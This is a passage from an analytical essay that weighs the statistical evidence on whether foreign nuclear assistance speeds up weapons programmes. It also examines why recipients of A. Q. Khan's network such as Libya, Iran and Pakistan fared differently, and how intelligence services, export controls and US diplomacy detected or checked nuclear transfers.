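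| Matched observations | 48 | 280 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The third row, a rise of 338 per cent, is the most informative because it covers only states that were trying to build the bomb. Most countries have never tried, so comparing Pakistan with Denmark mainly shows that Pakistan wanted one. Limiting the comparison to states that were trying roughly halves the estimated effect.

For the last row, Kroenig used matching, as in his study of suppliers, to compare recipients only with their closest counterparts. He describes the result as a rise of "more than 1,200 percent". The coefficient he reports gives 12.8 times the risk, a rise of about 1,180 per cent, so he seems to have turned the ratio into a percentage without subtracting the original risk. This error is trivial compared with the range of 1.7 to 96.

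Suppose a country trying to build the bomb has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each year, so its expected wait is 20 years. A hazard ratio of 4.4 cuts this to less than five years. At the bottom of the range the wait is about 18 years, and at the top it is little more than one.

### Nine bombs, three with help

In nearly all of the 5,901 observations, no state got the bomb. In a raw comparison, a quarter of the countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance got it, against about 4 per cent of the other countries (six of roughly 144).

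Kroenig tested how far his result depended on China, Israel and Pakistan. The result held when he removed any one of them from the analysis. When he removed any two, it was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. He didn't find this surprising, since only one successful recipient then remained. But it means his finding depends on as few as two suppliers' decisions, such as France's to help Israel and China's to help Pakistan.

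The number of control variables makes this worse. A common rule of thumb for such models is to have about ten events for every characteristic in the analysis. Kroenig's main model has nine characteristics and at most nine events. With so few events, the estimate for any one characteristic can shift a good deal when a researcher adds or removes another. Kroenig checked for this. He reran dozens of models, leaving out one control at a time, and tried other dates for the countries that never tested a weapon. He also added his measure of help to the models in two earlier studies, by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. The effect of help remained positive and significant each time.

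These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one choice of variables from a familiar list, but they can't make up for the small number of cases. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, notes that statistical studies have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors of nuclear proliferation. Only about ten countries have ever built the bomb, so some of those findings must be due to chance.

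The model also multiplies every recipient's risk of getting the bomb by the same amount, in the first year as in the thirtieth. A reprocessing plant takes years to build, so the true effect probably starts near zero and grows. Kroenig's case histories describe Iraq and Taiwan, which didn't get the bomb, as having received "little" sensitive assistance, although both count as full recipients in the statistics. The distinction is sensible, but he made it knowing how each country's programme had ended.

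### The challenge from national capability

A year after Kroenig's article, Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010) repeated his analysis in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*. They added the composite index of national capability, a widely used measure that averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, steel production, energy use, military spending and soldiers. With the index included, they found that sensitive assistance had little effect on whether a country got the bomb.

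They argue that a powerful country is more likely to build the bomb, with or without help. If powerful countries also receive more help, a study that measures power badly will attribute the effect of power to the help. Kroenig's yes-or-no measure of industrial capacity is crude because it treats a country that barely passes the threshold the same as the United States.

It is unclear, though, how the index could remove the whole effect. China has a large share of every total in it, so Soviet help is less necessary to explain China's bomb. But Kroenig's result survived when he dropped China. Israel's shares are tiny and Pakistan's are modest, so the index does less to explain their bombs. The more likely explanation is that one more variable can move the estimate a long way when there are only nine events. If so, the replication is good evidence that the original result is fragile, but much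 weaker evidence for the claim in its own title. The index may also absorb some of the effect it is meant to isolate, because a country working on a bomb tends to spend more on its armed forces.

Kroenig does not appear to have published a reply. The dispute still deserves a thorough treatment in which both sides report the full range of estimates under every reasonable measure of capacity.

### Civil agreements and technical cooperation

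Weaker forms of help are much more common, so researchers have more cases to study. Studying them also requires distinguishing between starting a weapons programme and finishing one, because help could affect one stage without affecting the other.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. He found this pattern even for help that most people regard as harmless, such as training scientists, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

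The main objection is that an agreement permits trade but does not show that any took place. According to Miller, more than twenty countries in the data set signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor, among them Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand. A government may also sign because it is already thinking about a bomb, in which case the agreement did not cause its interest. Kroenig's separate test of help with reactors also pointed in the opposite direction from Fuhrmann's result. He suggested that some countries may have given up the chance of a bomb in return for civil technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intends. His response to Fuhrmann appeared a year later, alongside those of three other scholars, as Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*.

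*Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, objects that research of this kind overshadows the role of nuclear supply in preventing proliferation. A supplier can attach conditions to its exports and threaten to stop them. This benefit may not show up in a study that counts agreements if the customers who gave up a weapons programme under such pressure were never likely to finish it anyway.

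In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical aid that the IAEA gives its members. Much of this aid is for medicine and farming, but some concerns the fuel cycle, which includes uranium processing and the handling of used fuel. Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving fuel-cycle aid were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. This finding is about whether countries try to get the bomb, and is little evidence about whether they succeed. The most serious objection is that members ask for the projects they want. A government secretly interested in weapons has good reason to request fuel-cycle training, so its intentions could explain both the request and the programme.

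### Power stations

Miller asked a narrower question in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), counting a country as having an energy programme only if it was running or building a nuclear power reactor. Twenty-eight countries with such programmes never pursued weapons. Only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had an energy programme before they pursued the bomb, and of those only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

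Miller then compared the chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000. It was 0.17 per cent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 per cent for the rest. When he included reactors under construction, the order reversed, to 0.51 per cent for countries with energy programmes and 0.20 per cent for those without. Countries that build reactors are usually richer and more industrialised. After he allowed for this, countries with energy programmes had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about seven times. The effect of energy programmes was not significant in any of his nine main models, and in seven it was slightly below zero.

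Having an energy programme made little difference to whether a country succeeded in getting the bomb either. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify because it kept its reactors secret and did not connect them to power lines. Counting it as having an energy programme changes the success rates from 44 and 38 per cent to 50 and 29 per cent. That looks more like a real advantage, but chance could still easily produce a gap of this size.

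Miller thinks that nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier and politically harder to get, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. An energy programme brings in foreign companies and inspectors, so outsiders see more. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of cases where the country had an energy programme and in 52 per cent where it did not. Countries pursuing weapons also faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme, against 9 per cent if they had none. A country with an energy programme also has more to lose. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American demands wanted to accept them, because they expected nuclear plants to supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

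The main weakness of this study, as Miller acknowledges, is its small number of cases. His percentages imply about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole period. The figure of 0.17 per cent is based on one country, Argentina, and a second case would have doubled it and put it above the rate for countries without reactors. Miller answers that if energy programmes had the strong effect many people assume, he would expect large positive estimates with wide margins of error, but most of his were small and negative. This is evidence against a strong effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

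He also looks only at whether states got weapons. Other researchers have counted 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without making a bomb, 15 of which had energy programmes. Miller argues that political pressure is a large part of why many of them stopped there. They are still much closer to a weapon than they would be without those facilities.

Miller's results and Fuhrmann's are compatible. A few years of training and a research reactor give a country useful skills without attracting much attention, and the country loses little if the supplier cuts it off. A power programme attracts a lot of attention and makes the country dependent on imported fuel.

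### Who gets help in the first place

All these studies face the problem of selection bias. Governments ask for nuclear help, and suppliers choose whom to help. If suppliers choose able and determined customers, those customers would succeed more often than other countries even if the help were worthless. Medical trials avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random, so the treated and untreated patients are alike on average.

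In the figures Kroenig published on his matching, countries that had received help were more capable and more threatened than the average country. Recipients passed his threshold for industrial capacity in about 75 per cent of observations, against 23 per cent for other countries. They had a long-standing rival in 76 per cent of observations, against 27 per cent for the others. Matching reduced both gaps to two or three percentage points.

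However, matching can only remove differences that somebody has measured, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb. All three successful recipients wanted it before they received help. Pakistan, for example, launched its weapons programme in January 1972, two years before France first assisted it. Kroenig's comparison among states pursuing weapons partly addresses this problem, but it groups governments that would sacrifice almost anything for a bomb with those that were keeping their options open.

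Selection affects civil help too. Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and their enemies' enemies, and these countries are likely to have enemies of their own. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* starts from the observation that governments opposed to proliferation give technical aid to countries that are contemplating weapons. If they do so partly because those countries worry them, the aid will look more dangerous than it is.

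The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Countries that can make everything themselves do not need help, so recipients may include many programmes that would have struggled alone. A simple comparison would then make help look less useful than it was. Kroenig's matched estimate was higher than his unmatched one, which he took as a sign that he had been underestimating the effect. However, the matched estimate's range of 1.7 to 96 is too wide to confirm this.

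The best substitute for a randomized trial is a case in which help stopped for reasons that had little to do with the recipient's ability. China still built a bomb after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and Pakistan built one by enriching uranium after France stopped helping it build a reprocessing plant. Both countries had already received useful help, so these cases do not show that they could have succeeded without any, but they suggest that determination explains some of the success that statistical studies attribute to assistance.

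### Seventeen attempts

Combining Miller's list of countries that pursued weapons after 1954 with Kroenig's list of recipients gives a simple check on the size of the effect.

| | Got the bomb | Did not get it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received sensitive assistance | China, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Taiwan | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Did not receive it | France, India, South Africa | Argentina, Australia, South Korea, Syria | 3 of 7 (43%) |

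The success rates are almost identical. This comparison is cruder than Kroenig's, since it ignores how long each country took and how rich it was, and it includes North Korea's bomb of 2006, which falls outside his period. Several entries are also open to question, and reclassifying a single country can make help look either useful or harmful. North Korea had separated plutonium before Pakistan helped it, and if it is counted as unassisted, the rates become 33 per cent with help and 50 per cent without. South Africa had extensive dealings with France, and if it is counted as assisted instead, the rates become 45 per cent with help and 33 per cent without.

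In the table, six of the ten countries that tried to get the bomb and received sensitive assistance failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that help is usually decisive. Help could still have mattered even if assisted and unassisted countries succeeded at the same rate, because it may have raised weaker programmes to the level of stronger ones. Pakistan, for example, had far less industry than France and still succeeded.

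The estimate of 4.4 for states already pursuing weapons is a better single figure to start from than 8.1 or 12.8, because it does not attribute the effect of the recipient's wish for a bomb to the supplier's help. It should probably be lowered somewhat to account for states' determination, which nobody has measured, and any calculation that uses it should also try a value close to 1. Civil nuclear help is more plausibly linked to starting a weapons programme than to finishing one, and the evidence gives no good reason to raise a country's estimated chance of finishing merely because it runs nuclear power stations.

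## Why did some recipients fail with the same help that others used?

Six of the ten countries that sought the bomb with sensitive assistance did not acquire one. Two of the six, Iran and Libya, bought centrifuges of the same Pakistani designs from the same sellers. Libya ordered far more than Iran but never enriched any uranium with what it bought, while Iran went on to run large enrichment plants. Pakistan built a bomb after starting with little more than the stolen originals of those designs.

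### Libya, Iran and Pakistan

| | Pakistan | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| First foreign centrifuge technology | Stolen designs, 1975 | Drawings and sample parts, 1987 | Information and components, 1991 |
| Fullest help | Chinese bomb design, uranium and enrichment support | Parts for about 500 used machines, then newer drawings | Order for a complete plant, a workshop and bomb documents |
| Engineers | Many, some with European experience | Three researchers at first, many later | Too few, and many of them foreign |
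| Industry | Weak, so it imported parts | Slow to make parts, but eventually made thousands of machines | Almost none |
| Suppliers on site | Chinese technicians, until the plant ran | None known | Short courses abroad, with more support promised |
| Result | Weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s | First enriched uranium in 2006, about 19,000 machines by 2015 | No enriched uranium |

The figure of 500 machines comes from an Institute for Science and International Security report that Dawn summarised.

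Libya's main difficulty was a shortage of skilled people. In 2003 it had between five and six million inhabitants, less than a tenth of Iran's population. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied Libya's programme through documents and interviews. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* she describes a state that could not educate enough scientists and hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian, some of whom went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Some equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment in its boxes because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of Libya's Soviet research reactor because its operators could not filter the cooling water. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without result. Braut-Hegghammer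 adds in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that some employees stayed away because of the commute, and others because they had taken second jobs to supplement their low pay.

Muammar Gaddafi had made this worse in the 1970s, when he dismantled most of the institutions of the Libyan state. His officials could not tell how badly the programme was going. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* reports that the programme's last director and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both believed Libya was five years from a weapon when it gave up the programme, an estimate that Braut-Hegghammer calls clearly unrealistic.

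Libya's suppliers also failed it. The rotating parts for its centrifuges never arrived, and Dawn reports that the network seems to have had trouble finding any workshop that could make them. So nobody can know whether Libya could have run the plant it ordered, but its record with the reactor suggests that it would have needed foreigners to run the plant for many years.

Libya gave up almost thirteen years after its first purchase, which complicates the comparison with Iran. At the same stage, Iran had done little more than test a few machines, so an observer in 2000 might have judged the two programmes about equally hopeless. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, called Iran's slowness a "mystery". Iran was slow partly because it hardly tried at first. But it had universities, an engineering industry and a nuclear organisation dating from the Shah's time, so when its leaders decided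 to spend more on centrifuges, they had people to assign to the work.

Pakistan moved faster. Its atomic energy commission had been sending scientists abroad for training since the 1960s, and Khan's laboratory had enriched some uranium before the Chinese technicians came, so the technicians were helping people who already understood much of the work. They probably saved Pakistan time, but Iran's later success suggests that a country can manage without foreign experts on site if it has enough engineers of its own and is willing to wait.

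### Could new suppliers make controls useless?

When the Khan network came to light, some specialists expected many more sales of this kind. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) distinguished suppliers inside the formal exporters' groups from "second-tier" suppliers outside them, mostly developing countries. The leading example of second-tier trade was the exchange of Pakistani centrifuges for North Korean missiles, and Braun and Chyba called such networks of exchange "proliferation rings". North Korea wanted another route to a bomb after agreeing in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production.

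Braun and Chyba feared that members of a ring would develop their own manufacturing and stop needing Western firms. Export controls on those firms would then no longer matter, and each new programme would be cheaper and quicker than the last. Governments would have to rely on changing what countries wanted. Braun and Chyba noted that as late as 1990, analysts could still describe second-tier suppliers as mostly cautious exporters with little very valuable to sell.

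The argument depends on the members being able to make things, and the Khan network only partly supports it. Turkish workshops assembled electrical equipment for Libya from parts imported from Europe and elsewhere, according to Dawn, and the Malaysian factory's contract covered about 15 per cent of the components Libya had ordered. The network had moved production to countries with weaker controls, but it still needed firms in the first tier. At an event described in Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), Albright suggested that a network as widespread as Khan's is hard to organise and therefore rare. No comparable network has come to light since 2004. That does not refute Braun and Chyba, because they were describing what would happen unless governments acted, and governments did tighten their controls.

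A year later, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery challenged this kind of pessimism in *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005). He criticised "proliferation determinists", who thought that only aggressive export controls or the overthrow of governments could stop determined states with decentralised suppliers. He argued that the networks were shaped like a star, with Pakistan at the centre, and that customers lacked the experience to manage alone or to supply one another. Persuading Pakistan to stop would therefore do more than pursuing everyone else in the network. He found that Libya, Iran and North Korea had not cut their development times significantly despite all they had bought.

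North Korea tested a bomb the following year, but with plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not speed up that test. Braun and Chyba write that North Korea's reactors seem to be based on a 1950s British design, which its engineers copied from published literature. Montgomery's judgement on Iran has held up less well, because Iran's programme grew enormously after 2005.

### Knowledge that people carry

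Montgomery's argument rests on tacit knowledge. The best-known general account of it is a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, who interviewed American nuclear weapon designers. The designers relied on judgement built up over years of work and testing, and new colleagues learned it by working beside them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, this judgement would die with its holders. Later designers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the skill, and in that sense the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb.

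Their evidence is strongest for advanced warheads, where even experienced designers find it hard to predict the effects of small changes. A simple first bomb is less demanding. Newcomers also have less to learn by hand now, because they can buy machine tools and computers that do work that once needed a master craftsman.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists some of what a country needs to build a bomb, besides the will to do so: fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, and a test site. A supplier can send the material and the plants and lend some of the specialists, but the recipient has to provide the institutions.

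The Wilson Center's profile *Alexander H. Montgomery* includes the claim that every later nuclear programme took longer than the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first bombs. This is weak evidence about how hard it is to transfer skill, because the United States spent about two billion dollars during the war and employed well over 100,000 people, far more than Pakistan or Israel could have. A poorer country might take twice as long as the United States and still finish many years sooner than it would have without copying.

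Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the Khan transfers slowed their recipients down. Urenco had dropped the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, and his copy was incomplete, inaccurate and lacked the designers' reasons for their choices. Pakistani engineers gave up their plans for a simpler machine to build Khan's, which Pakistani industry could not make without foreign parts. Montgomery cites an estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. Iran and Libya received the same difficult machine second-hand and without quality control. Khan later said that they "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

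Khan had an interest in making his sales look harmless, so that remark deserves little weight. The six-year figure is better evidence, but the countries in the two-year average probably had stronger industries than Pakistan and would have been quicker with any design. Pakistan also ended up with a working plant and the bomb. Libya had achieved nothing with centrifuges in the 1980s, so it had hardly any progress to slow. The argument works best for Iran, which might have built a working machine sooner if its engineers had designed a simple one themselves. But Iran's three researchers were unlikely to get far with any design.

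### Badly run programmes

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011) that foreign help can weaken a programme through its effect on scientists' careers. He objects to what he calls the "give-get" model, in which whatever one country gives, the other gets. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Foreign training and contacts make leaving easier and complaining safer, so a government finds it harder to keep its best people on a secret project that other countries disapprove of.

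His example is Yugoslavia, which received generous civil nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when controls were minimal. Its scientists emigrated or quarrelled with the government, and the programme collapsed. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to do the same, but, in the words of the Carnegie Endowment, "they didn't deliver". Yugoslavia is a single case, and Khan's return from the Netherlands shows that foreign ties can also help a weapons programme.

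Hymans later extended the argument from scientists' careers to the way governments treat them. According to a review roundtable from ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, he distinguishes "legal-rational" states, run by rules and professional officials, from "neo-patrimonial" ones, where power depends on personal ties to the ruler. Neo-patrimonial rulers interfere, and the scientists stop behaving as professionals. Montgomery cites research that personal dictatorships, apart from military ones, try for the bomb more often than other governments but succeed less. Hymans's contrasting case is China, where Mao gave the project high priority and its manager, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to run it well.

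Braut-Hegghammer agrees that such regimes waste their resources, but she found little micromanagement in Libya or Iraq. Neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein understood the science, their scientists told them only part of the truth, and the state had no one able to check. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. If Hymans is right, a dictator would do better by leaving his scientists alone, but in Braut-Hegghammer's account he already does, and he cannot tell whether they are working. Pakistan's experience fits partly with each account, since Khan's freedom led to enriched uranium as well as to the sales abroad.

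Iraq's case suggests that poor management delays a programme but does not necessarily make it fail. A reorganisation in 1987 and equipment from Germany and elsewhere got the programme moving. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had the bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

Hymans estimates in *Achieving nuclear ambitions* that at least half of the weapons projects begun since 1970 have definitively failed. Bad management, his explanation, fits Libya well, but the count overstates how often it is to blame because it includes failures with other causes. Taiwan's officials gave way to American pressure, and war and inspections ended Iraq's programme.

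### Kemp's centrifuge programmes

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls cover. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. They concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, because the machine had stayed the same while ordinary engineering had improved enough to build it.

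Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", while LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the number at 13 of 20. On either count, about two-thirds of the programmes succeeded with modest resources.

Several of those countries, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich and well governed, so the claim that "many or most" developing countries could do the same is partly an inference from how few people and tools the work needed. Building a working centrifuge is also only a step towards building a plant, which needs thousands of them running together for months. Kemp's evidence best supports the claim that a country that fails to buy centrifuges may still be able to build its own.

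Kemp's and Montgomery's claims can both be true. Montgomery holds that a foreign design is hard to use without its designers' experience. The engineers Kemp describes did not need that experience, because they chose a simple machine and acquired the tacit knowledge themselves by designing and building it. Kemp accepts that knowing how to run a research and development programme is still hard, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose own institutions held them back. He thinks that controls can make such weaknesses worse, and that they still help to restrict better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb.

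Kemp and Hymans disagree about how many countries have this trouble. Kemp expects it in only a small subset of future programmes, while Hymans sees it in much of the developing world. They studied different groups. Kemp counted centrifuge programmes, many in countries that never built a bomb, and Hymans counted weapons projects, which dictators are more likely to start. Hymans's group is the better guide to what the next government seeking a bomb will achieve.

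### Access and absorption

Montgomery uses the term "absorption capacity" for the money, organisation and ability to experiment that a user needs to adopt a technology. It is a different quantity from access, which is whether the country has obtained the technology at all. Some simple arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let s be the chance that a country would succeed by itself, and a the chance that it could make a particular transfer work. If it carries on with its own project as well, and the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the transfer raises its chance of success by

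a × (1 − s)

If it drops its own project for the imported one, the change is a − s, which can be negative. The figures below are invented for illustration and are in percentage points.

| Recipient | s | a | Change if it keeps its own project | Change if it drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly run, few engineers | 2 | 5 | +5 | +3 |
| Able engineers, little industry | 30 | 60 | +42 | +30 |
| Strong industry and institutions | 90 | 95 | +10 | +5 |
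| Good home project, unsuitable import | 60 | 40 | +16 | −20 |

Libya resembles the first row, Pakistan the second and a country such as Japan the third. Help matters most to recipients in the middle, because the weakest cannot use it and the strongest do not need it. The last row represents Montgomery's argument that imported designs displace better ideas at home. The assumption of independence overstates recipients' chances of success, since the managers who ruin one project would probably ruin the other.

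If Kemp is right, s is already high for most countries, and help adds little to their chances, though it may still save them time. If Hymans is right, both s and a are low for many of the governments that most want a bomb. Either way, the average effect of help would be smaller than its effect on a country like Pakistan. Kroenig's statistics cannot show which explanation is right, because his measure records only access to help and so gives Libya and Pakistan the same value.

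A country's ability to use help is harder to measure than its access to help. If we infer that ability from whether the country succeeded, using it to explain the outcome is circular. Evidence from before the transfer or from other projects avoids this problem. In Libya's case, such evidence includes clogged reactor pipes and ten fruitless years of centrifuge work, which anyone could in principle have documented before the network's main deliveries began in 1997.

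Absorption also changes over time, and a country can keep a drawing for decades. *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*, in Foreign Policy in Focus, presented Hymans's 2012 article on why weapons programmes often fail as an explanation of Iran's inability to finish its work. Iran still has no bomb, but by 2025 it was making highly enriched uranium in quantity. Its capacity to use what Khan's network sold it grew long after the sales ended, so an estimate of its absorption from the 1990s would have been badly out of date.

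## How well can nuclear transfers be detected and stopped?

Dutch intelligence officers suspected A. Q. Khan of spying in the mid-1970s, but his export business ran until late 2003. Most of the dates below come from Laufer's chronology and *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, an article in The New World by the writer Tom Arms and Greg Treverton, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council under Barack Obama.

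| Date | What intelligence services knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–75 | Dutch officers suspected Khan and told the CIA | At Washington's request, the Dutch did not arrest him |
| 1979 | American agencies learned of the enrichment plant at Kahuta | Washington cut off aid to Pakistan, but imposed no serious sanctions after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan |
| Mid-1980s | Agencies watched Khan buy for Pakistan and missed his first moves to sell | Dutch prosecutors did not renew their case against him |
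| 1989 | The CIA learned of the 1987 sale to Iran | Very little |
| 2000 | American and British services had partly penetrated the network and linked it to Libya | They kept watching |
| 2001–02 | British analysts concluded that the network was central to Libya's programme | Pakistan removed Khan from his laboratory, but his business continued |
| October 2003 | The services knew which containers on a ship to Libya held centrifuge parts | Western governments diverted the ship and seized them |
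| December 2003 to February 2004 | Libya disclosed its purchases | Pakistan detained Khan, who confessed |

### Two decisions to wait

The CIA chose the first delay in stopping Khan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, recalled that Washington told the Dutch to "just let him go ahead" because American officers would follow Khan and learn more. The New World dates one request to 1975 and another to 1986, while Laufer puts both in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The agency learned about Pakistan's purchases by following Khan, but nobody noticed when he began selling.

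Washington's need for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan then made it harder to act. Under a 1985 law, the president had to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and presidents did so until 1990, by which time the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. When the CIA learned of the sale to Iran, its analysts thought the sale was a one-off or had led nowhere. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, date the first Western suspicions slightly later, to the early 1990s, but agree that governments did little about them.

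The second delay, from 2000 to 2003, is easier to defend. By then the services had sources close to Khan, and one CIA official later claimed they had been "inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms". Arresting one dealer would have warned the others, so the services waited until they could identify the suppliers, banks and shipping companies too. Meanwhile, Libya received its uranium gas, its workshop, the bomb documents and the first large deliveries of centrifuge parts.

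This delay did little harm in Libya because the Libyans could not use what they had bought, but the intelligence services did not know that. According to *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a report by a US presidential commission on intelligence, American analysts had regarded Libya as an "inept bungler" before 1999. When evidence of the purchases arrived, they moved their estimate of the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007. The commission concluded that they had judged correctly what Libya possessed but had confused buying equipment with being able to use it. Governments therefore let the deliveries continue while their analysts thought a bomb might be only a few years away.

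The first delay, when the Dutch did not arrest Khan in 1975, did far more harm. If they had arrested him, Pakistan would still have had its plutonium project and perhaps China's help, but Iran, Libya and North Korea would have had to find centrifuges elsewhere. Albright and Hinderstein think that without Khan's network, Iran would probably not have managed to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Kemp argues that most states can build a simple centrifuge themselves, which suggests that Iran would only have lost time. Either way, the intelligence gained from leaving Khan free did not prevent any of his sales to Iran.

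### The seizure of October 2003

On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-flagged ship carrying goods from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to RUSI, officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse.

The United States and Britain now had physical proof that they could show Libya without revealing their informants. Gaddafi had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s, so the seizure probably hastened his decision to give up the programme rather than causing it. The seizure also helped Washington press Pakistan. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, recalled warning President Musharraf in early 2004 that the Americans would make what they knew public within weeks. Pakistan detained Khan soon afterwards.

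Even this operation missed some of the ship's cargo. Centrifuge parts made in Turkey reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported them. The seized containers held the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment, so earlier ones had presumably got through. Albright and Hinderstein credit the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led arrangement under which governments cooperate to stop such shipments. The initiative has no organisation or budget, and its members need to be told which ship to search, which in this case took years of intelligence work.

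Albright and Hinderstein suspect that news of the seizure came out too early and gave some members of the network time to destroy evidence.

### Export controls and Resolution 1540

South Africa's and Turkey's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group made some of Khan's purchases easier. Their companies could import sensitive goods from other members with almost no checks on the intended use. Workshops then sent the finished parts to Dubai under false declarations, and dealers there repackaged them for Libya.

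In May 2004 the group decided that every member should have a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government block an unlisted item that might be meant for a weapons programme. Members already told one another about exports they had refused, but not about those they had approved. This is an important gap because a smuggler with a convincing cover story gets an approval. Albright and Hinderstein wanted members to share key approvals as well, and supported a proposal by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, for a binding treaty on export controls. Governments have not negotiated one.

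In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to make it a crime to help private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to maintain effective export controls. This closed a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose drafters had aimed it at governments rather than private traffickers like Tahir. Albright and Hinderstein expected that some developing countries would resent duties they had not negotiated, and that many would lack the lawyers, customs officers and money to carry them out. The resolution also does little to stop transfers that a government itself approves.

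Controls can be useful even when they don't stop a programme. In the late 1970s, American officials dealing with Pakistan thought that export controls backed by intelligence could at least delay its bomb and make it more expensive, according to papers published by the National Security Archive. The Khan network's customers faced similar problems, paying high prices for poor-quality goods.

### American pressure over French plants

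In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States opposed both sales, and neither buyer got a working plant from France. South Korea gave up the project, while Pakistan got the bomb by another route.

*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes the first stages of a successful American effort to stop an ally's programme. White House staff set out the plan in 1975. Jan Lodal and David Elliott told Henry Kissinger that the embassy would warn the Koreans that the French plant could jeopardise American nuclear help, including a loan for their second American-built power reactor (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*). Another memo, published by the National Security Archive, put the sum at risk at $249 million.

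The South Koreans resisted. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, explained that Washington treated them differently from Japan because Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. By December 1975 the South Koreans were asking what nuclear help they would get if they cancelled. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that Canada, which was selling South Korea reactors, also refused to go ahead without assurances, and that the two countries reached an agreement in January 1976. France cooperated too, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

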